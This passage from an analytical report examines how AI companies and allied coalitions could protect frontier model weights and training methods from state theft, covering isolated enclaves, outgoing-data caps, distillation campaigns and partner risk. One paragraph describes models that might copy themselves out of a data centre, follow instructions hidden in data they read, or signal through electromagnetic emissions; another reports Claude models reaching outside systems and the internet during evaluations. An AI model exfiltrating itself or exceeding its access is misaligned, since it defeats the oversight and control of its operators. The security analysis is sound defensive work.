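The building requirements are one reason for the long wait. The standard requires every machine with network access to protected information to be inside a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals, normally with no windows, and pipes and cables must pass through without breaking the seal. These requirements affect where a company builds and how it lays out the building, so it can't easily convert a data centre that is already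 full of computers.

Getting suitable chips also takes years. The standard calls for AI processors that can prove their identity, block unapproved software and hide data from the computer they are plugged into. Designers have to build these features into a chip before sending it for manufacture, so a company that asks for them later has to wait for the next design. Fourteen of the 43 controls concern purchasing and suppliers, such as inspecting for counterfeit parts and screening outside developers.

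The third delay is vetting staff. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and reserves the highest for the custodians of the weights. AI Frontiers reports that an ordinary US government background check can take months or even years. Private companies can check people faster themselves but have less information, and according to the standard, they may need the government's help to screen people well enough.

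Nobody knows whether suitable chips will arrive in time, or whether a company's security chief can credibly certify the company's own buildings, as the standard proposes. The standard also has no settled method for screening foreigners and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent level. A coalition would need one before it could put an allied custodian in charge of weights.

### How the defences work

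After training a model, a company that wants to keep the weights from a state first reduces the number of copies and keeps a record of the rest. Each copy needs its own protection, and the company can't protect copies it has forgotten about. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware, even laptops.

Next, the company reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. Most employees need only a model's answers or the results of an experiment, which they can get through a program that never gives them the weights. The program should be short and simple enough for specialists to check completely. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed program makes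 the cut less important, because people with access can do their work without being able to copy the weights.

The company then puts the machines that use the weights on an isolated network, which the standard calls a Weight Enclave. The standard allows only approved, digitally signed code to run there. A limited connection lets questions in and answers out, but the enclave has no route to the internet. A wider protected network around it handles work that does not need the weights. Someone who breaks into the company's email system would still have to get through both networks to reach the weights.

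Isolation fails if an attacker has already tampered with the equipment inside, so the company also vets its hardware. Before accepting AI processors, it tests a sample of them, for instance to check that they reject unsigned code. It keeps the weights encrypted until they reach the processor, which has to decrypt them to do its calculations. Because the weights are exposed there, the standard also asks for chips that detect physical tampering and can erase sensitive data in response. Encrypted traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

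Some people still need powers that could be used to steal the weights. The company therefore requires two people, at least one of them a custodian, to approve any sensitive operation. It enforces this rule in software, for example by giving each person only part of a key. The standard also requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and custodians must escort visiting repair staff. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets. Two-person approval makes a lone insider much less dangerous, but a foreign intelligence service could still recruit both people or trick the second into approving a request that looks routine.

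### Capping outgoing data

The last defence is a hardware device on the outgoing connection that limits how fast any data can leave. It is meant to work even if all the other defences have failed and an attacker can read the weights from inside the enclave. The weights are a huge file and most of the model's answers are short, so a low enough limit lets the answers through while making theft very slow. The standard requires a limit but doesn't specify one, because the right limit depends on the size of the model.

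Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days

Over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection, the same theft would take less than half an hour. 231 days is slightly longer than the seven-month lead that Mahmood estimated in April 2026, so a rival might match the model on its own before the download finished.

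A thief who used the whole connection would also leave no room for legitimate answers, and somebody would notice. If the thief used only a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft would take more than six years.

Adding sites weakens the cap. If four sites hold the same file and each has the same cap, an attacker who has broken into all of them can take a different quarter from each and finish in about 58 days, instead of the 231 needed from one site. If the holder has a seven-month lead, the rival would then have the model about five months early. The holder could restore the 231 days by giving each site a quarter of the original cap, but each site could then send out only a quarter as many answers. Compression also helps the attacker. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, would cut the time to about 58 days from one site and about two weeks from four.

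The cap is also much more practical for some uses than for others. If a token takes about four bytes and a model writes 50 tokens a second, each answer in progress uses 200 bytes a second. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second then allows 500 answers at once, which might be enough for a research group or a small ministry. A consumer service writing a million answers at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and at that speed an attacker could take the whole file in under three hours. The standard suggests sending out only final answers and discarding the much longer reasoning that often precedes them. This would reduce the data sent out, but probably not enough for a mass-market product.

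RAND found heated disagreement among experts about these caps. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that the caps would be useful and compatible with normal work for a model with a few hundred users, but ineffective and severely disruptive for one with millions.

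A cap on network transfer speed can't stop someone from walking out with a disk. The standard requires companies to use encrypted disks for transfers too large to send under the cap, so couriers and storage rooms need protection too. The cap also does little to protect algorithmic insights, because a megabyte of code would get through in ten seconds.

### What security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the government to own them. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These could test the technology and give the government somewhere to put a model that turns out after training to be more dangerous than expected.

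Researchers would also work more slowly. Many like to write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again. The standard bans this interactive work inside an enclave, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Researchers could still experiment freely with less sensitive models on the wider network. Large training runs are harder to accommodate, because companies may want to spread them across several data centres and the standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. Customers would also see some outages last longer, because engineers could not plug an outside device into a broken SL5 system to find the fault.

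The effect on hiring may be the hardest drawback to accept. AI Frontiers cites one measure by which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many might not pass a government background check. Thiergart argues that American clearances are too slow for the industry and that separating teams as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Nevo replies that SL5 would require this only of the small groups who work directly on the frontier models. His argument works for the weights, but less well for training methods, which far more people have to know.

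Security rules that drive away good researchers or delay each new model also shrink the holder's lead, which leaves less to protect. A company with a two-month lead would be foolish to accept a three-month delay to guard it, unless the model was dangerous enough to keep from everyone.

### Can anyone protect a model in daily use?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Part of the problem is that a computer running a model has to load the weights, read text from strangers and send back answers, and it may do this millions of times a day. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract the weights. He contrasted this with encryption keys, which decades of testing have shown can be used 100 million times without being exposed. Researchers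 have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could keep a model running for users at SL5 at all.

At the other extreme, some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker. That is hard to believe, because SL3 was designed to stop criminals and insiders, and state hackers have broken into companies and government agencies that have far more experience with espionage than AI companies do.

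A more plausible reply to the pessimists is that delay and detection are enough. Weights lose value as better models appear, so a defender who holds off a thief for a year has protected most of that value. Each extra obstacle also forces the attacker to take more steps, any of which might reveal the attack. Thiergart makes a modest version of this argument. She thinks SL5 is still achievable, and that defenders can make attacks much more expensive whether or not they reach it.

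RAND's own evidence weakens the argument in two places. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so a defender can't count on noticing a theft that takes eight months. And a state that has already paid for its hacking tools can reuse them cheaply, so raising the price of an attack may deter it less than the full cost of developing those tools would suggest. A stolen model can also remain dangerous after a better one is released, for example if it can help someone make a biological weapon.

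Delaying a thief is therefore most convincing as a defense when it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft, as when hardware caps the outgoing data of a model that needs to send out little. A coalition could plausibly protect a model that it keeps for research or for a few government users. It has much less reason to be confident that it could protect one that serves the public, at least with companies' current security.

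### AI on both sides

AI is changing how much protection each level gives. RAND based its higher levels on the assumption that states know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, while criminals know of few. In May 2025 Thiergart described how someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the software that runs most servers. Less than a year later, Anthropic was restricting Mythos because it was so good at finding such flaws. Once criminals can use these models, they can carry out some attacks that used to require a state, and a company that leaves its defences unchanged becomes less secure. In August 2026 more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

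Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, far more than people could check by hand. Nevo proposes automated tools to audit this code and replace the unsafe parts. He still expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can try a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install fixes on systems that people depend on. AI companies are better placed than most defenders because they can run an unreleased model on their own code before any outsider has it. But a model that finds software flaws won't stop a supplier from tampering with a chip or an employee from accepting a bribe.

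Thiergart also wants companies to treat their AI systems as a new kind of insider, since a model that writes code and runs experiments may have more access than most employees. It might try to copy itself out of the data centre, or an outsider might manipulate it with instructions hidden in the data it reads. The standard requires companies to screen all incoming data for such instructions, but says the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It also calls for shielded racks around the machines that hold the weights, partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware gives off.

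## Why do methods and abilities leak even when weights do not?

A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead. A rival can learn the training methods from the people who use them, train its own model on the guarded model's answers, or make the same discoveries independently. Defences designed to stop the theft of a large file do little against any of these.

### Methods have no single home

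RAND's rules for weights keep them on servers and off laptops, which prevents many kinds of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended that work to algorithmic insights and found no equivalent rule for methods. Researchers keep code on their own machines, discuss results in chat, and present them to executives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

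Their study drew on 20 experts and added six routes of attack to 38 carried over from the work on weights. One is to poison training data so that the finished model leaks secrets. The other five are low-tech: reading a screen over someone's shoulder, watching or listening from outside the building, doing the same from inside, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know. This kind of spying can be enough on its own to steal a method, but it is at most one step in stealing weights, because nobody can copy terabytes by looking at a screen.

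The experts considered spies and indiscreet employees the most serious threat. They also thought amateurs could use several routes, including leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The companies' own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal a method to an employee who is not allowed to see it.

Even a company's most valuable ideas can be simple enough to give away in a conversation. Participants in the study's workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

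### Five levels of protection for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level assumes that the company also protects its weights, since a thief can work out some methods from a stolen model. A company can aim for different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

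| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted laptops, approved channels for sensitive messages, exit procedures for leavers | Little |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or removable disks for AI research, formal labels for sensitive documents, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
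| ISL4 | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, no outside coding assistants, strict rules on foreign travel | Severe |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected insights, government-style clearances, living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping the work going |

The paper suggests that many AI companies may already meet the first two levels, and that ISL3 resembles what careful defence contractors do. Companies would probably need government help to reach the higher levels. ISL4 limits how much an employee planted by a foreign state can see, but such an employee would still be difficult to detect. The vetting at ISL5 addresses this more directly, though still imperfectly.

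The experts disagreed about the physical measures. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded and soundproof rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that strict security would slow research, but the experts differed over whether protecting the secrets was worth the delay. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say in the assessment.

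The study also leaves companies to decide which insights to protect. This is hard to do in advance, because a company may not know for months which of its experiments was important.

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more hopeful about keeping methods secret. He compares AI companies to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though some employees could give it all away in an hour's conversation. He also guesses that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. The comparison shows that ordinary commercial secrecy can work for compact ideas. It is weaker evidence for how well such secrecy would work against states, which can spend far more on a theft than a competing trading firm would.

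### What one sentence can save

Suppose a rival wants its model to reason better and has eight plausible training methods to try. Each test takes three weeks and uses all the rival's spare chips. If only one method works and the rival has no idea which, finding it will take 4.5 tests on average, or 13.5 weeks. Then, at a party, a researcher from the leading company remarks, "We wasted months on the others; only rewarding the final answer worked." The researcher handed over no file and may not remember the conversation, but the rival now needs only one test to confirm the method, which saves it 10.5 weeks on average.

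A stolen weight file is more useful at first than the sentence from the party, but it loses value as newer models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have been tripling the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, that is a 15-fold annual increase in "effective compute". If that continued, a model stolen today would be competing a year from now with models trained on 15 times as much effective compute. The sentence from the party could still be improving the rival's new models then, unless a better method had replaced it. However, the rival has to believe the remark before acting on it, and a country with few chips might get more from the file.

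### Distillation, step by step

Even if a model holder's staff stay silent, the model's answers can reveal a lot about what it can do. Those answers can also be used to train another model, a technique called distillation.

The developer of a weaker model, the "student", collects many prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

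For each token, a program calculates a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If p is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training reduces the penalty by raising p, and when p reaches 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. After many examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same type the way the teacher would. The original form of distillation also copies the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose, but customers of a commercial model usually see only the text.

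Answers that show the teacher model's reasoning are especially useful. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, this step-by-step reasoning is the most expensive ability to build and the one where American companies lead most clearly. Companies can try to hide the reasoning, but they don't always succeed. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process that security researchers at Xint reported in October 2026. The flaw let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

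Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At four bytes a token, that is 16 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of a two-terabyte weight file. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second on outgoing data would delay the theft of that file by 231 days, but it would let 16 gigabytes through in about 44 hours, and it would not distinguish answers collected for distillation from any others.

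### The September advisory

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

The fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges. They also allege that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation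 is the core of how the firms develop AI.

The firms allegedly hid their identities by sending requests through cloud providers, through services that resell access to many models and strip out details about the user, and through a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations". If one route closed, their software switched to another. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

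DeepSeek allegedly targeted reasoning and specialised skills such as legal work. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The advisory lists models, dates and skills for each company but doesn't include the account records or traffic behind these claims, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have merged two campaigns or made a mistake. The general charge is still credible, because three competing companies had reported similar activity and the technique is cheap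 and well known.

The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July. By then, Fable had been available to the public for only about 18 days, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot could have collected a few billion tokens in that time and used them in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have built most of a very large model that way. It may also have learned from the older American models on the agencies' list.

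DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, but the Chinese government did reply. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

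The ministry is right about the technique, which the agencies call legitimate and useful. They object to customers breaking terms of use and disguising who they are. But Chinese research papers make the blanket denial harder to accept. The Jamestown Foundation found published work on distilling reasoning and on avoiding detection, much of it by researchers with ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or the state's Academy of Sciences.

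### How much ability passes this way?

Based on evidence it calls patchy, Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier with several times less computing power. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which was roughly the gap between the leading American companies and their poorer rivals. For a narrow skill, the saving can exceed a hundredfold.

Small distilled models are much less capable than the original. On a difficult science test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a developer still has to build its own equipment for that.

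The effect of distillation also depends on the company. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought the queries that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were too few to matter much for DeepSeek's next model (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). Anthropic attributed far more to Moonshot (3.4 million exchanges) and MiniMax (13 million). Epoch AI thinks MiniMax's exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model after its main training.

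American officials have taken comfort from the idea that a distilled model is always worse than the original. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, and the April memo said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. Bessent is probably right that a company can't get ahead by imitation alone. But a company that uses less computing power to catch up can use more of it to develop its own ideas, and might get ahead that way.

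### What this means for partners' accounts

Giving an allied bank an account on a model that the public can already use adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation. Chinese firms can allegedly buy billions of tokens through middlemen, so they don't need to break into the bank.

A restricted model such as Mythos is different because approved partners' accounts may be the only way to reach it. The 44-hour calculation applies to a single ministry running 500 answers at once. If the holder instead limited each partner to 10 million tokens a day, one stolen account would need 400 days to yield 4 billion tokens, while ten would need 40. Quotas slow copying, but less so as the number of partners grows. A narrow skill such as writing exploits might take far fewer tokens to copy.

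The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A partner bank that started checking all of its software the night it gained access would also look suspicious, and if the AI company secretly gave it worse answers, the bank might miss a flaw it had joined the programme to find. A coalition would have to agree in advance that the company would ask an approved partner about suspicious behaviour before degrading its answers.

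### When two companies find the same thing

A rival may be able to find a method without the holder's people or model. In late October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions, grows exponentially with the number of values to be chosen. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have learned the answer from that release.

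It happened again on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure of reasonable size can compute the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but is far harder to calculate.

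If either company had kept its results secret, the other would still have had them within days or weeks. However, secrets may usually last longer than these cases suggest, because both companies are at the frontier and knew exactly which famous problems to attack. A rival with weaker models might have needed much longer, and outsiders can't deliberately try to reproduce a training trick they have never heard of.

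Even so, a product can show rivals that something is possible, which helps them decide what to research. Epoch AI gives two examples. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months.

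### The cryptography findings

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography are the most serious test yet of whether AI secrets can be kept. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

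The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The companies had found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. A pause in America would not stop a foreign team with a good enough model, and it could delay the people working on replacements.

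There is still a strong case for restricting the details. Defenders need time to replace vulnerable systems, and having to rediscover a flaw delays an attacker. But the delay helps only while defenders are making repairs. An ally that doesn't know which systems to replace gets no benefit from it, so whoever holds the details has a reason to tell the ally at least which systems those are.

### The lead limits what secrecy is worth

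The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long others take to catch up. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

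Like other comparisons of released models, these figures may understate the lead, and distillation may have narrowed the gap further. They also depend on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, but an overall result like this can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill.

Suppose that a rival would need T months to obtain a secret by its own efforts, and that the secret will stay useful for S months. A theft today can help the rival for at most

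min(T, S) months

A stolen secret benefits the thief only until the thief would have had it anyway (T months) or would no longer want it (S months), whichever comes first. If the thief is seven months behind, stealing a model that stays useful for a year gives at most seven months of benefit. Stealing a training trick that nobody else would find for a year, but that something better will replace in six weeks, gives six weeks of benefit.

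The limit applies to a single theft. A spy who stays in place can pass on each new secret as it appears, keeping the rival close behind for years without doing the research itself. Keeping that spy out is therefore worth much more than protecting any one file or method. Situational Awareness similarly argues that a country is better off progressing at 90% of its former speed and keeping its results than progressing at full speed and losing everything.

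A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal. At the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a leader three months ahead has about twice as much as the follower, and one seven months ahead has nearly five times as much. If AI systems took over most AI research and tripled the pace, a three-month lead would mean nearly eight times as much. Situational Awareness argues that in such a period a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the technology safe, while a lead of one or two months would force a reckless race. It also warns that a rival could steal a model able to do AI research and use it to erase the lead at once.

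That argument is strongest for secrets a rival can use immediately, such as the weights of an automated researcher or the details of a broken cipher. It is weaker for training methods, because the thief still has to train a model and most methods become obsolete sooner when progress is faster. A coalition that expects rapid progress therefore has more reason to guard its newest models for a few months, and less reason to keep a year-old technique from its allies.

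## How much does each added partner raise the risk of theft?

Giving a partner its own copy of the weights raises the risk of theft by nearly the full chance that a thief would succeed against that partner. Giving a partner only an account adds much less to that risk, though it gives an attacker another way to use the model. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, because most thefts by states stay hidden for years. A simple probability model can still show which facts about a partner matter most.

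### Adding up the sites

Let p be the chance that a thief takes the weights from a particular site within a year. The site then has a 1 − p chance of getting through the year safely. If the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one doesn't change the odds at another, multiplying these chances gives the probability that every site stays safe. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

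1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The percentages put into this formula are invented. A holder with one site has a 5% chance of having the weights stolen in a year. If it gives copies to three partners who protect them equally well, the chance of a theft from at least one of the four sites rises to 18.5%. If one of the four sites is careless and has a 20% risk instead, the chance rises to 31.4%.

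To keep the combined risk of theft across four sites at the 5% of a single site, each site would need a risk of about 1.3%. The holder and all three partners would each have to cut the chance of theft by roughly three quarters.

The formula also gives the effect of adding one more partner:

added risk = the new partner's risk × (1 − the existing risk)

A partner with a 5% risk of theft adds 4.75 percentage points to the total if the existing risk is 5%, but only one point if it is 80%, because a thief would probably have got the weights anyway. An added partner therefore raises the total risk most for a holder that protects its own copy well. If a holder spent tens of billions of dollars to cut its own risk to 1%, then gave a copy to a partner with a 20% risk, the total risk would be 20.8%.

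### Attackers choose their targets

The formula treats thefts at different sites as independent events, but a thief can compare the sites before attacking. An intelligence service with enough staff may attack all of them. RAND's estimate that leading state hackers can run more than 100 operations a year suggests that they could easily handle four sites. A service able to make only one serious attempt would choose the weakest site.

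| Risk at the four sites | Attacker tries all four | Attacker tries only the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 18.5% | 5% |
| One at 20%, three at 5% | 31.4% | 20% |
| One at 20%, three at 1% | 22.4% | 20% |

Cutting the careless site's risk of theft from 20% to 5% helps more than eliminating the risk at the other three, whichever way the attacker behaves. A coalition that lets each member set its own standard could waste a lot of money on members that are already careful.

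The risk at a site also depends on what it holds. A research ministry may have gone years without a serious break-in because nobody wanted its files, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would protect a frontier model. Better security at the holder's own site can make the ministry an even more attractive target. Publicity may also make a target more attractive. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a challenge for hackers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

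### One flaw, several break-ins

Partners often buy the same software, so one flaw could let a thief into several sites. If each site's risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft. Suppose each of four sites has a 5% risk, including a 2% chance that a shared flaw opens all four. The chance of at least one theft is then 13.5%, instead of the 18.5% the formula gives for independent risks. If the whole 5% came from the shared flaw, four copies would be no riskier than one, since a thief gains nothing by stealing the same weights again.

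That would be a poor reason for everyone to use the same software, because the 5% would probably rise. An attacker who wouldn't spend a year looking for a flaw in one ministry's system might do so if the same flaw opened four. The partners would also depend on the same supplier to fix the flaw. But specialists can check one shared system more thoroughly than four different ones, so a coalition with few specialists might still prefer a shared system.

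In October 2026, researchers' AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They accessed some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Other companies that use the same software might have had the same weakness.

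A supplier can also repeat a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems to a misconfigured outside test environment. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the same outside partner had built all four. These cases involved models reaching outside systems rather than theft, but the four failures were clearly not independent.

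### How often do people leak?

A coalition's attack surface depends on more than its number of sites. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence, points out that some parts of the attack surface, such as security systems, grow with the number of projects, while others, such as people and buildings, grow with total size. A partner that sends 20 researchers to the holder's site adds only people, while one that opens its own data centre adds both people and a site.

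In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLoS ONE, 2016), David Robert Grimes estimated how often people give secrets away and tested whether conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing could stay hidden. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a year, the chance that someone leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for N identical sites. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of exposure in a standard formula for rare events to calculate the chance that the secret comes out within t years.

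He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | Leaks per person per year | Roughly one leak per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 244,000 person-years |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 238,000 person-years |
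| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 person-years |

At the lowest estimated leak rate per person, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, compared with only 42 at the highest rate. If 1,000 people in a coalition could leak a secret, the chance that one of them would do so in a given year is 0.4% at the lowest rate and 22% at the highest. That range is too wide to help much in deciding how many people to clear.

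The paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, its graph showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) changed the equations in *Correction* and said his conclusions stood because they assumed groups of constant size. One of his critics, the writer Martin Robbins (2017), agreed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the error made little difference to those conclusions.

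Robbins had more serious objections to the data. Grimes had only three cases, and for PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff. Robbins thought only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have been involved. If the true number was 300, the leak rate would be 100 times higher than Grimes estimated. Grimes had deliberately chosen large numbers to give his hypothetical conspirators the best possible chance of keeping their secret.

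Another problem pushes the estimate the opposite way. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objected in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Including those that never did would lower the leak rate, but nobody can count them. Grimes had acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. Nobody can check whether they did, so even his lowest rate could be too high or too low.

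Hagen also discussed an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. At the FBI, for example, Frederic Whitehurst revealed misconduct he had taken no part in. Hagen replied that all three whistleblowers at least worked for the institutions involved. For a coalition, the relevant number is therefore how many people could come across a secret at work. That may be far more than the number on an official access list, but far fewer than the number in the building.

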